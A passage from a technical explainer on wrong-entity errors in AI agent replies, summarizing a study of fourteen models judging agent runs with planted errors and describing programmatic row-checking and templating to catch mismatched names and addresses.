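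*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* tested more models as judges. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took records of agents at work and planted an error in half of them. The errors included false assumptions in the agent's plan, bad tool calls and misread tool results. In the misread results, which are the closest to a wrong-entity error, the agent called the right tool and then distorted or left out part of what it returned.

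Fourteen models had to decide whether each run contained an error. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Accuracy on English runs | Accuracy on Chinese runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.8% | 49.9% |

On the English runs, GPT-5.4 scored less than two points higher than Llama-3.3-70B, a much older open model, so using a stronger judge helped little. On the Chinese runs, most models scored close to chance.

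The planted errors were meant to be subtle, and the overall accuracy doesn't separate misread results from bad plans or tool calls. Qiu and colleagues also trained two small models to detect the errors. The training improved the models' results on the study's own test but worsened them on agent runs from another collection. A detector trained on one company's conversations may therefore need new examples before it works on another's.

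### Checking and filling in values by program

When the table is available, a program can do part of this work without judging language, by looking up which row each value comes from. For "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct", it finds the name in one row and the address in another, and rejects the reply. Checking only that each value occurs in the tool's output would miss this error, because the hospital's address occurs there too.

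This check fails for "It's located at 899 Ames Ct" because the reply has no name to compare. The builders can avoid this problem by having the model state which row it is answering from in a part of its output that the driver doesn't hear. The program then compares every value in the reply with that row. If a reply covers two places, such as "Sigona is 3 miles away and Willows is 5", the program has to check each place separately.

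In a stricter design, the model writes a template that points to cells instead of values, for example "[row 4, name] is located at [row 4, address]", and the program fills in the text from the table of eight places. The address is then always a real address, and the program can reject a template that joins the name in row 4 to the address in row 5. The program also has to reject table values that the model writes as ordinary words, or the model could bypass the template.

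Having a program fill in the values may not prevent wrong-entity errors. Older pipelines did this too, and DAMD's replies still contained many wrong entities. Row numbers remove some guesswork about which record to use, but the model can still choose the wrong row. If a driver needs gas and the model writes row 5, which is the hospital's record, the reply will be about the hospital.
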